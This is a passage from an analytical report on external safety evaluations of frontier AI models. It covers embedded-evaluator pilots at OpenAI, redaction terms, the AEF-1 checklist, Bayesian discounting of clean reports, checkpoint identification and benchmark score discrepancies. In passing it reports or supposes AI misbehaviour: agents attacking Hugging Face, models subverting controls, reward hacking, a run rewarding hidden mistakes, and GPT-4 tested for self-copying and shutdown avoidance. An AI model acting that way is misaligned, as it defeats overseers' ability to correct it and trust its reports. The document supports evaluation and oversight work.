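METR also describes a pressure from outside the contract. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and this influenced both the offer of silent exit and METR's reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness is a reason to believe them. But the report is a much better source on the industry than on any one company, and a lack of criticism of a company doesn't amount to praise.

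### The embedded pilots of November 2026

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Companies became much more interested in this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" too.

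OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the detail. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and readers should probably treat Goodfire's findings as those of a supplier.

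#### Transluce and the models nobody outside may hear about

Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They will be able to read transcripts, safety documents and the raw reasoning of a handful of models, at least one internal-only. OpenAI will pay for computing but not for the work. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

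Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is very broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce is allowed to tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

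The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even after studying one for six weeks. If Apollo is right that the worst problems can arise long before release, this restriction covers the findings that embedded evaluators are there to make. A full, unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read it. Outsiders will have to judge OpenAI's alignment tests from what Transluce can report about released models.

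#### Apollo and the company attestation

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess.

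OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. This is a real concession compared with the 2025 excerpts, under which even the terms were confidential.

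Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that one training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo finds the same thing in the training records, it can report it, subject to redaction. If it finds no record, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

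There are sensible reasons for such a rule. An engineer might be mistaken or know about only part of the run, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell whether the engineer was wrong, the lawyers were cautious, or the truth was embarrassing. The rule also weakens interviews when they are most valuable, which is when staff know something that nobody wrote down.

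#### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism has been about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. No assessor can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders are missing.

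OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

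The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them, but worries that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under an agreement with the White House and did not mention the pledge. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

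The pilots' publication terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 excerpts, with the large exception of the bar on internal-only models. Narrow access is a different problem because it affects what evaluators find, and a redaction statement won't mention conversations that never took place.

### Two yardsticks for the terms

As OpenAI said, the industry had no settled standard for embedded evaluations, but evaluators had written down what they wanted. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1, dated 4 December 2025, as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. METR used AEF-1 for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

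AEF-1 is useful to a reader mostly for the disclosures it requires. Section 2.2 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Section 5.4 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives the developer advance notice of security flaws that it could fix and that attackers could otherwise exploit, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Evidence missing from a report may be missing only until the developer has fixed the flaw.

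Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers AEF-1 full of loopholes. The checklist question about staff employment covers only work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals routinely ask about the recent past, and *PNAS* goes back 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that section 2.2 would not stop one AI company from controlling an organisation that evaluates its rival. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but the stake alone would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

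One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The assessment's checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist didn't show the conflict, but readers could find it in METR's own disclosures about its process, which Bak-Coleman links to. In another example, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, and Bak-Coleman found no sign of this in the report's checklist.

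These are fair criticisms of the checklist. Section 2.4 is broad enough that a conscientious evaluator would disclose a job offer anyway, but people tend to answer only what they are asked, and adding a question about the past four years would be easy. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, which is close to what METR said about its own judgement calls. Disclosure doesn't remove that incentive, and evaluators who depend on voluntary access can't easily escape it.

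The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is more demanding. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as highly privileged employees, and protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. They want companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, and redactions to be temporary and made only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. They also want evaluators to be able to talk to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say.

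Transluce's pilot meets some of these conditions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, has editorial control within the two restrictions, and can raise concerns directly with the board's committee. The pilot falls short on access and on the grounds for redaction, and the terms Transluce has listed include neither a time limit on redactions nor protection against retaliation. Three of Transluce's leaders are presumably aware of these gaps, since they had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier.

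GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate concerns. A pilot of six weeks or four months falls far short of this, though it may be a reasonable start.

The table compares the published terms with those in the open letter, which is a proposal that no company has to follow.

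| Arrangement | Who approves publication | What the developer may have removed | May the evaluator disclose the limits? | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | OpenAI, in writing and in advance | Any confidential information, including all outputs of non-public models | Only with permission, because the terms are confidential | Nobody named in the excerpts |
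| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI, with an informal understanding that it checks only for confidential material | Confidential information and, in law, conclusions that depend on it | Yes, METR did so in a report that OpenAI approved | Nobody named in METR's note |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) | METR; each company approves the release of its own non-public facts | Any non-public information about the company | Yes, though METR noted only redactions it considered highly relevant | METR and the company between themselves; the company could leave silently |
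| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI (2026) | Transluce, after OpenAI has seen the report and requested redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; results on internal-only models are barred | Yes, including refusals of access | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (2026) | Apollo publishes; OpenAI may request redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including refusals to attest | OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover dispute resolution |
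| Open letter (2026) | The evaluator | Only information in five protected categories, for a limited time | Yes | Evaluators may go straight to the board |

### How much to discount a clean report

A reader who knows the terms still has to decide what to make of a report that found nothing wrong. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to work out the effect of different terms. For a clean report it reads

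P(problem | clean report) = P(clean report | problem) × P(problem) / P(clean report)

In this invented example, evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 200 (20 per cent) have a serious problem. The evaluators find the problem in 70 per cent of those 200, so they catch 140 and miss 60. They raise no false alarms on the 800 sound models.

If the evaluators publish everything, the public sees 860 clean reports, and 60 of them are about models with a serious problem. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model has a serious problem from 20 per cent to 60/860, or about 7 per cent, so the evaluation is very informative.

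Suppose developers get half of all adverse findings removed, so 70 of the 140 discoveries never reach the public. If each removal leaves a report that looks clean, readers see 930 clean reports, and in 130 of them a problem was removed or missed. The chance that a clean report hides a problem is then 130/930, or 14 per cent, twice what it would be without removals.

Removal could also mean that no report on a company appears at all. A company that learns of an adverse finding might withdraw, as participants in the Frontier Risk Report could have done. Some sound companies would withdraw too, perhaps because the work took too much staff time or their lawyers were nervous. Suppose 10 per cent of sound companies do.

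| What the public sees | Models with a serious problem | Sound models | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report, when nothing is removed | 60 | 800 | 7% |
| A clean report, when removal leaves a clean-looking report | 130 | 800 | 14% |
| A clean report, when removal leads to silence | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| Silence after an evaluation began | 70 | 80 | 47% |

When removal leads to silence, a clean report is nearly as reassuring as it would be with no removals at all. The bad news shows up in the silence, which raises the chance of a problem from 20 per cent to 47. (This assumes that companies never withdraw when the evaluators have missed their problem. If they withdrew as often as sound companies do, the last two figures would be 7 and 49 per cent.)

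Letting evaluators disclose their limits has a similar effect, because it helps readers tell damaged reports from the rest. In the earlier case, where removal leaves a clean-looking report, evaluators might warn readers about 80 per cent of the 70 removals, or 56. If 5 per cent of the other 860 reports, or 43, carry the same warning because the developer removed something harmless, the chance of a problem is about 60 per cent for a report with a warning and 9 per cent for one without. Readers never learn what the developer removed, but they recover most of what they lost through the removals. That is a strong argument for the rights that Apollo and Transluce negotiated, provided that they use them.

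The removal rate is the least certain number in the example, and half is probably far too high for evaluators like METR. Sato and METR reported that redactions changed no conclusions about GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some unwelcome findings are also published. According to NPR, METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. But nobody publishes a list of findings that developers blocked, so outsiders can't estimate the rate with any confidence. If removal always leaves a clean-looking report, a removal rate of 10 per cent gives a chance of about 8 per cent, and a rate of 90 per cent, which would make the report almost worthless, gives 19 per cent.

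The quality of the test matters just as much. If evaluators find only 30 per cent of serious problems and publish every one, a clean report still leaves a 15 per cent chance of a serious problem, slightly higher than after a good test with half its findings removed. A week of testing with a weak harness could easily make a clean report less reliable than a developer's removal of findings would. Restrictions on access belong in this part of the calculation, because an evaluator who can't talk to the right employee will find fewer problems.

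The 47 per cent chance of a serious problem when no report appears applies only if the public knows that an evaluation began. Suppose there are another 4,000 models that nobody evaluated, 800 of them with a serious problem, and that outsiders can't tell these 4,000 from the 150 whose developers withdrew. Of the 4,150 models without a report, 870 have a problem, or 21 per cent. That is almost the same as the reader's starting estimate, so the reader learns little from the lack of a report.

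The Frontier Risk Report allowed companies to withdraw without public notice, so the public could not tell whether any had. By contrast, OpenAI and its assessors announced their pilots in November, before Transluce's staff were due to start work. If one of the promised reports never appears, people outside will know it is missing and can ask why.

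## Establishing which model was tested

Readers also need to know which version of a model an evaluator tested, and the product's name doesn't tell them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions, tested before OpenAI released the model in June 2026. The task involved designing genetic sequences to get past the safety screening that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. The launch candidate refused. A "railfree", or helpful-only, version got past one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that a real attacker would find inconvenient. Someone could therefore accurately report either result as a finding about GPT-5.6 Sol.

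A name can also cover several ways of running the same weights. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, is GPT-5.5 run with extra parallel computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it judged that the Pro setting could materially change the risk.

### The facts that identify a system

Eight facts are usually enough to tell one tested system from another. The table lists them for Heron, the invented model that solved 60 of 200 hacking tasks.

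| Fact | Entry for Heron | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier or hash | Checkpoint 41, hash beginning 9f3c | The developer has many checkpoints and may release another one |
| Date | 9 to 13 March 2026 | Shows how long the developer had to change the model before launch |
| Safeguards | Filters off, trained refusals on | A refusal usually counts as a failure, so safeguards can hide ability |
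| System prompt | The evaluator's own, published in full | Standing instructions change what the model attempts |
| Tools | Command line and Python, no internet | A model without the right tool may fail a task it could otherwise do |
| Reasoning budget | "High" setting, 10 million tokens a task | More tokens often mean more successes |
| Number of attempts | One a task | If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance, five attempts would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time |
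| Harness version | Harness 2.3, task set 1.1 | Evaluators fix broken tasks and scoring errors, and scores move |

A hash of the model's weights is the best identifier. Readers can't check it because computing it requires the weights, but an auditor with access to them could do so years later. The hash doesn't cover the software that runs the weights, which can have faults of its own. Without a hash, the evaluator has to rely on the developer's description. SecureBio was careful to signal this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that its main results came from a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

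The harness can matter as much as the model. In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. Its preliminary estimate in OpenAI's Codex harness was under an hour. The comparison is rough because METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both, but a reader who saw only the second figure would think the model much less capable.

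Benchmarks have versions too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's method page for a set of very hard mathematics problems, includes a log of changes. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept reaching the token limit. In January 2026 it found a grading fault in one problem and a wording error in another, and adjusted several models' scores.

Even published figures may change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its advance draft for journalists listed the model's score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, while the live post listed 99.99. Fortune (2026) also compared copies of the post saved at different times and found that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent within three hours, then rose to 83 the next day. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments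 between draft and final version are normal. That explains the difference between the draft and the post, but not the changes made after the post was published. OpenAI (2026) also updated the system card for GPT-5.5 a day after publishing it. Anyone who cites a figure should keep a dated copy of the page.

### Early versions of GPT-4

In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, by which they meant roughly human-level ability across many kinds of thinking. They had worked with a text-only version while OpenAI was still developing the model, and OpenAI never released that version to the public.

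"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" supports its claims mostly with a long series of examples. In one, GPT-4 did multiplication and addition much better when the researchers told it to write out every step. It got everything right with numbers up to 40, and 90 per cent right with numbers up to 200. A sceptic could type the same sums into the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, but if it did worse, they couldn't tell whether the researchers had been mistaken or OpenAI had changed the model.

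Critics at the time concentrated on the training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Marcus argued in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that nobody could seriously test the paper's central claim without access to that data, and The Decoder raised the same problem. Marcus was right, but the missing checkpoint was a separate problem. If OpenAI had given outsiders the exact version that Microsoft used, they could have reproduced the transcripts, but they still couldn't have told whether the model was reasoning or recalling its training data.

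A safety finding from the same month had the same weakness, with more at stake. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines, acquire money and computing, and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the centre had several early versions, which it could not fine-tune, and never had the deployed version. The deployed version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions, and wrote that a reliable judgement would require the centre to test and fine-tune the final model.

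This reassuring result came from a weaker model than the one released, so it understated the risk. For harmful content, testing an early checkpoint of the same model overstated the risk. In the same document, OpenAI distinguished "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safety training, from "GPT-4-launch", and found that the launch version behaved much more safely in most cases.

### What happened to o3's scores

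OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Outside testers then got much lower scores than those OpenAI had announced.

| Who ran it, and when | Version | Problems | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Preview | FrontierMath, possibly the older set of 180 | Undisclosed, "aggressive" | 25.2% |
| Epoch AI, April 2025 | Released | FrontierMath, 290 | Epoch's harness and token limit | About 10% |
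| ARC Prize, December 2024 | Preview | ARC-AGI-1, 100 semi-private | 6 samples a task | 75.7% |
| ARC Prize, December 2024 | Preview | Same 100 | 1,024 samples a task | 87.5% |
| ARC Prize, April 2025 | Released | Same 100 | "Low" setting | 41% |
| ARC Prize, April 2025 | Released | Same 100 | "Medium" setting | 53% |

#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, created by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems that would typically take a specialist hours to solve. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 per cent, according to Epoch (Fortune, 2025), so o3's 25.2 per cent in December 2024 was startling (The Decoder). Four months later, Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model had scored about 10 per cent in Epoch's own testing.

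The model, the computing budget and the set of problems may each have changed between the two tests. The evidence is strongest for the budget. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, had attributed the December score to "aggressive" computing settings, and Business Ghana reported that OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10 per cent or less and one of 25 or more. Epoch got 11 per cent when it tested o3-mini. If each pair of scores came from one model, the settings alone were enough to produce the whole gap. Glazer didn't know what the higher setting involved. It could have been more computing, tools, a better harness or a vote among many answers, and Glazer was fairly sure that the public couldn't use it.

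The change of problems probably explains much less of the drop. A score of 25.2 per cent on the older set of 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Epoch has published ten of the 300 problems in the main collection and tests models on the other 290. Suppose the 300 include all 180 older problems. If o3 had solved the same 45 problems and failed every newer one, it would have scored 45/290, or 16 per cent. If those 45 had included all ten published problems, it would have scored 35/290, or 12 per cent. A change of problems could therefore produce most of the drop only if o3 could not solve any of the newer ones, which is hard to believe.

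OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the released model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the December version. Nobody outside OpenAI ran the December version on FrontierMath, so the effect of that change is unknown and may be small. Whichever change was responsible, a customer in April 2025 could not buy a system that solved a quarter of the problems.

#### ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests models on visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. It tested both versions of o3 itself on the same 100 puzzles, so the problem set can't explain any difference in their scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) also shows that giving the same preview model about 172 times as much computing raised its score by 12 points and increased the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560 at list prices.

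ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 53 per cent on the medium setting, 23 points below the preview's cheaper run. The released model returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize scored the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 16 points below the preview.

Several changes could together account for those 16 points. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. It had trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles but did not train the released version on them directly. Every computing tier on sale was also smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested in December. Separating these effects would require running the preview at the released model's budget, or testing a preview that had never trained on the puzzles.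 As of December 2024, ARC Prize had not tested a preview without that training.

The score for the released model's "high" setting was especially misleading. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right, close to the preview's best score. But it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30 per cent, if it had failed the rest, to 93 per cent, if it had solved them. ARC Prize published the figure with a warning and kept it off the leaderboard.

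#### Who had the FrontierMath answers

Readers also need to know whether the developer had the test questions in advance. For FrontierMath, they learned this late. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising at the time, for which OpenAI would get only the questions.

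Epoch's contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it disclosed the funding but not the ownership or the access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch has said that it should have been more transparent.

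None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch AI is free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, and it can use the 50 held-out problems to detect gross cheating. If a model scored 25 per cent on 240 problems with known answers and 10 per cent on the other 50, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. A fall from 25 to 20 per cent could easily be chance.

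### Llama 4 and the variants nobody saw

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a high score from LMArena. On this website, also known as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version, as Meta later acknowledged. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customised.

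A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the mix-up was part of a wider practice. Using data on 2 million votes and 243 models, they found that LMArena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. In the month before Llama 4 came out, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, or 43 counting those for image tasks. LMArena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one the public could use.

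Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same ability and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points (the scores work like chess ratings). By luck alone, the highest score will average about 20 points, or two standard errors, above the true value. If the variants do differ, the company also learns which style of answer voters prefer, and may then release a model with a different style.

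Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. Singh and colleagues disclose this and accept that there are good reasons for private testing. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

LMArena disputed the paper, replying that any developer can submit more models and that a company which submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. This reasonably answers the complaint about fairness, but a reader who sees one score still can't tell whether it was the company's only attempt or the best of 27. The same doubt applies to confidential safety tests, although there a developer would prefer the variant that looks least dangerous. An evaluator's report should therefore state how many checkpoints the evaluator received and how it chose the one it reports.

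### How long evaluators have, and with which checkpoint

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a model before deployment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the durations that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research, which miclchen spot-checked, and the list leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

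| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
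| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days, or four weeks. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before launch. A modest update may need less time, but Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in the last two weeks before launch and decided against any formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a hurried assessment that found no problems.

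#### METR and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Evaluators also spend less time with the right model than the length of the window suggests. According to a dated log in an appendix to METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November.

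METR collected its main results after the warning, which left it two days before the draft went out. Some of the supporting evidence is older. METR gave the model two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model failed all ten attempts, but six were by the early checkpoint. METR labels such results clearly, so a reader can exclude them. Without the log, outsiders would not have known that there were two checkpoints or a bug.

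The log can't prove that the version OpenAI launched was the one from 7 November. METR relied on OpenAI's word for that and for other assurances, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but any identification of the model should list them as assumptions.

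#### SecureBio and GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. It ran its written biology tests on the later checkpoint, with reasoning set to "xhigh" and OpenAI's biological content filter off. The model scored 52 per cent on a test of practical virology, a higher score than any human expert who had taken it. SecureBio ran each written test at least ten times, so the score is precise, with a stated error of 0.3 points.

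Some of these results apply to the product more than others. The virology score is good evidence of what the model knows, and the model refused none of the questions. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters running, so it drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts once deployed. To address this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release. It reported that the system refused 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best systems.

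SecureBio has since adopted such practices as rules. It tries to test model versions as close as possible to the deployed configuration, asks separately for versions without safeguards, and discloses which configuration it tested and when it had access. It also tells readers if it considers its access insufficient.

#### What system cards disclose about later changes

Developers sometimes warn that a result is out of date, most plainly in the GPT-4 card's admission about the final version. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published when the models launched. The GPT-5.4 in that card may therefore not be the same version as the GPT-5.4 in the earlier card. OpenAI also says that its estimates of how often GPT-5.5 would break its content rules in ordinary use cover the model without its other safeguards,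 and that it expects lower rates in the real product.

These warnings are useful but general. To apply a particular result to the released product, a reader needs to know what the developer changed between that test and the launch, and system cards don't list those changes for most results.

### Deciding whether a finding carries over

The following procedure works for any finding about a version that the public may not have.

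1. **Fill in the eight facts twice**, once for the tested system and once for the released one. Count a blank as a possible difference. If a report gives no token budget, for example, the reader shouldn't assume that it was generous.

2. **Find out who vouches for the checkpoint.** A matching hash that an independent party has checked is strong evidence. A developer's statement that a checkpoint was final, like the one METR received, is reasonable evidence if the evaluator reports it as such. A shared product name is hardly evidence at all.

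3. **Work out which way each difference pushes the result.** Better tools, longer context and more computing tend to make a model more capable. Filters and refusal training make it less willing to help, though somebody may get round them. Tuning for chat could push either way, as could a bug.

4. **Match the differences to the form of the claim.** Proof that a tested version did something remains true of that version, and a single success with the released model extends it. A rate needs a new measurement after any change that could affect the behaviour. An absence claim carries over only if none of the differences could make the behaviour more likely. The Alignment Research Center's finding about GPT-4 fails at this step, because OpenAI itself listed improvements that could have helped the model.

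5. **Compare the possible change with the margin.** A large difference between versions may not matter if the result was far from any threshold, and a small one may matter if it was close.

6. **Repeat part of the test on the released model**, as soon after launch as possible and with the original settings. An evaluator who kept the result for each task can do this with a modest sample. Safeguards need a test on the finished product in any case.

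Suppose Heron's developer launches the model in May 2026. The checkpoint is new, the filters are on, and customers can use 100 million tokens on a task instead of the 10 million that the evaluator allowed in March. The developer reports that Heron solved 30 per cent of the hacking tasks, below its threshold of 40 per cent.

The filters lower the success rate, at least for customers who can't evade them, but the larger budget raises it. In the British hacking tests that OpenAI cited, the same tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent. A gain of that size would take Heron from 30 per cent to about 48, well past the 40 per cent threshold, even without any improvement from the new checkpoint. Heron might gain much less, since 59 per cent was the top of the range, but a gain of one-third would be enough to reach the threshold. The developer can still report that an earlier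 checkpoint solved 60 of 200 tasks with 10 million tokens each, but not that the model on sale is below the threshold until somebody has tested that model with the larger budget.

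## Repeating the test and comparing the results

An outsider who has a report and access to the released model can start by recomputing the result from the original data, if the developer or evaluator has published it. This takes almost no effort and may show that the dispute is only about the calculation. Rerunning the test takes more effort and is possible only if the report contains enough detail. The outsider then has to decide whether the new score really differs from the old one.

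### Re-analysis: OpenAI's loss records

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) how well its models since GPT-3.5 could predict text after pretraining, before any later training. AI companies rarely share this kind of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to base shared safety limits on this measure, so mistakes in it could have serious consequences.

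The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

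loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 90 per cent would have a loss of 0.11.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) re-analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical correct token therefore became about 2 per cent more likely each year before the break and about 17 per cent more likely each year after it.

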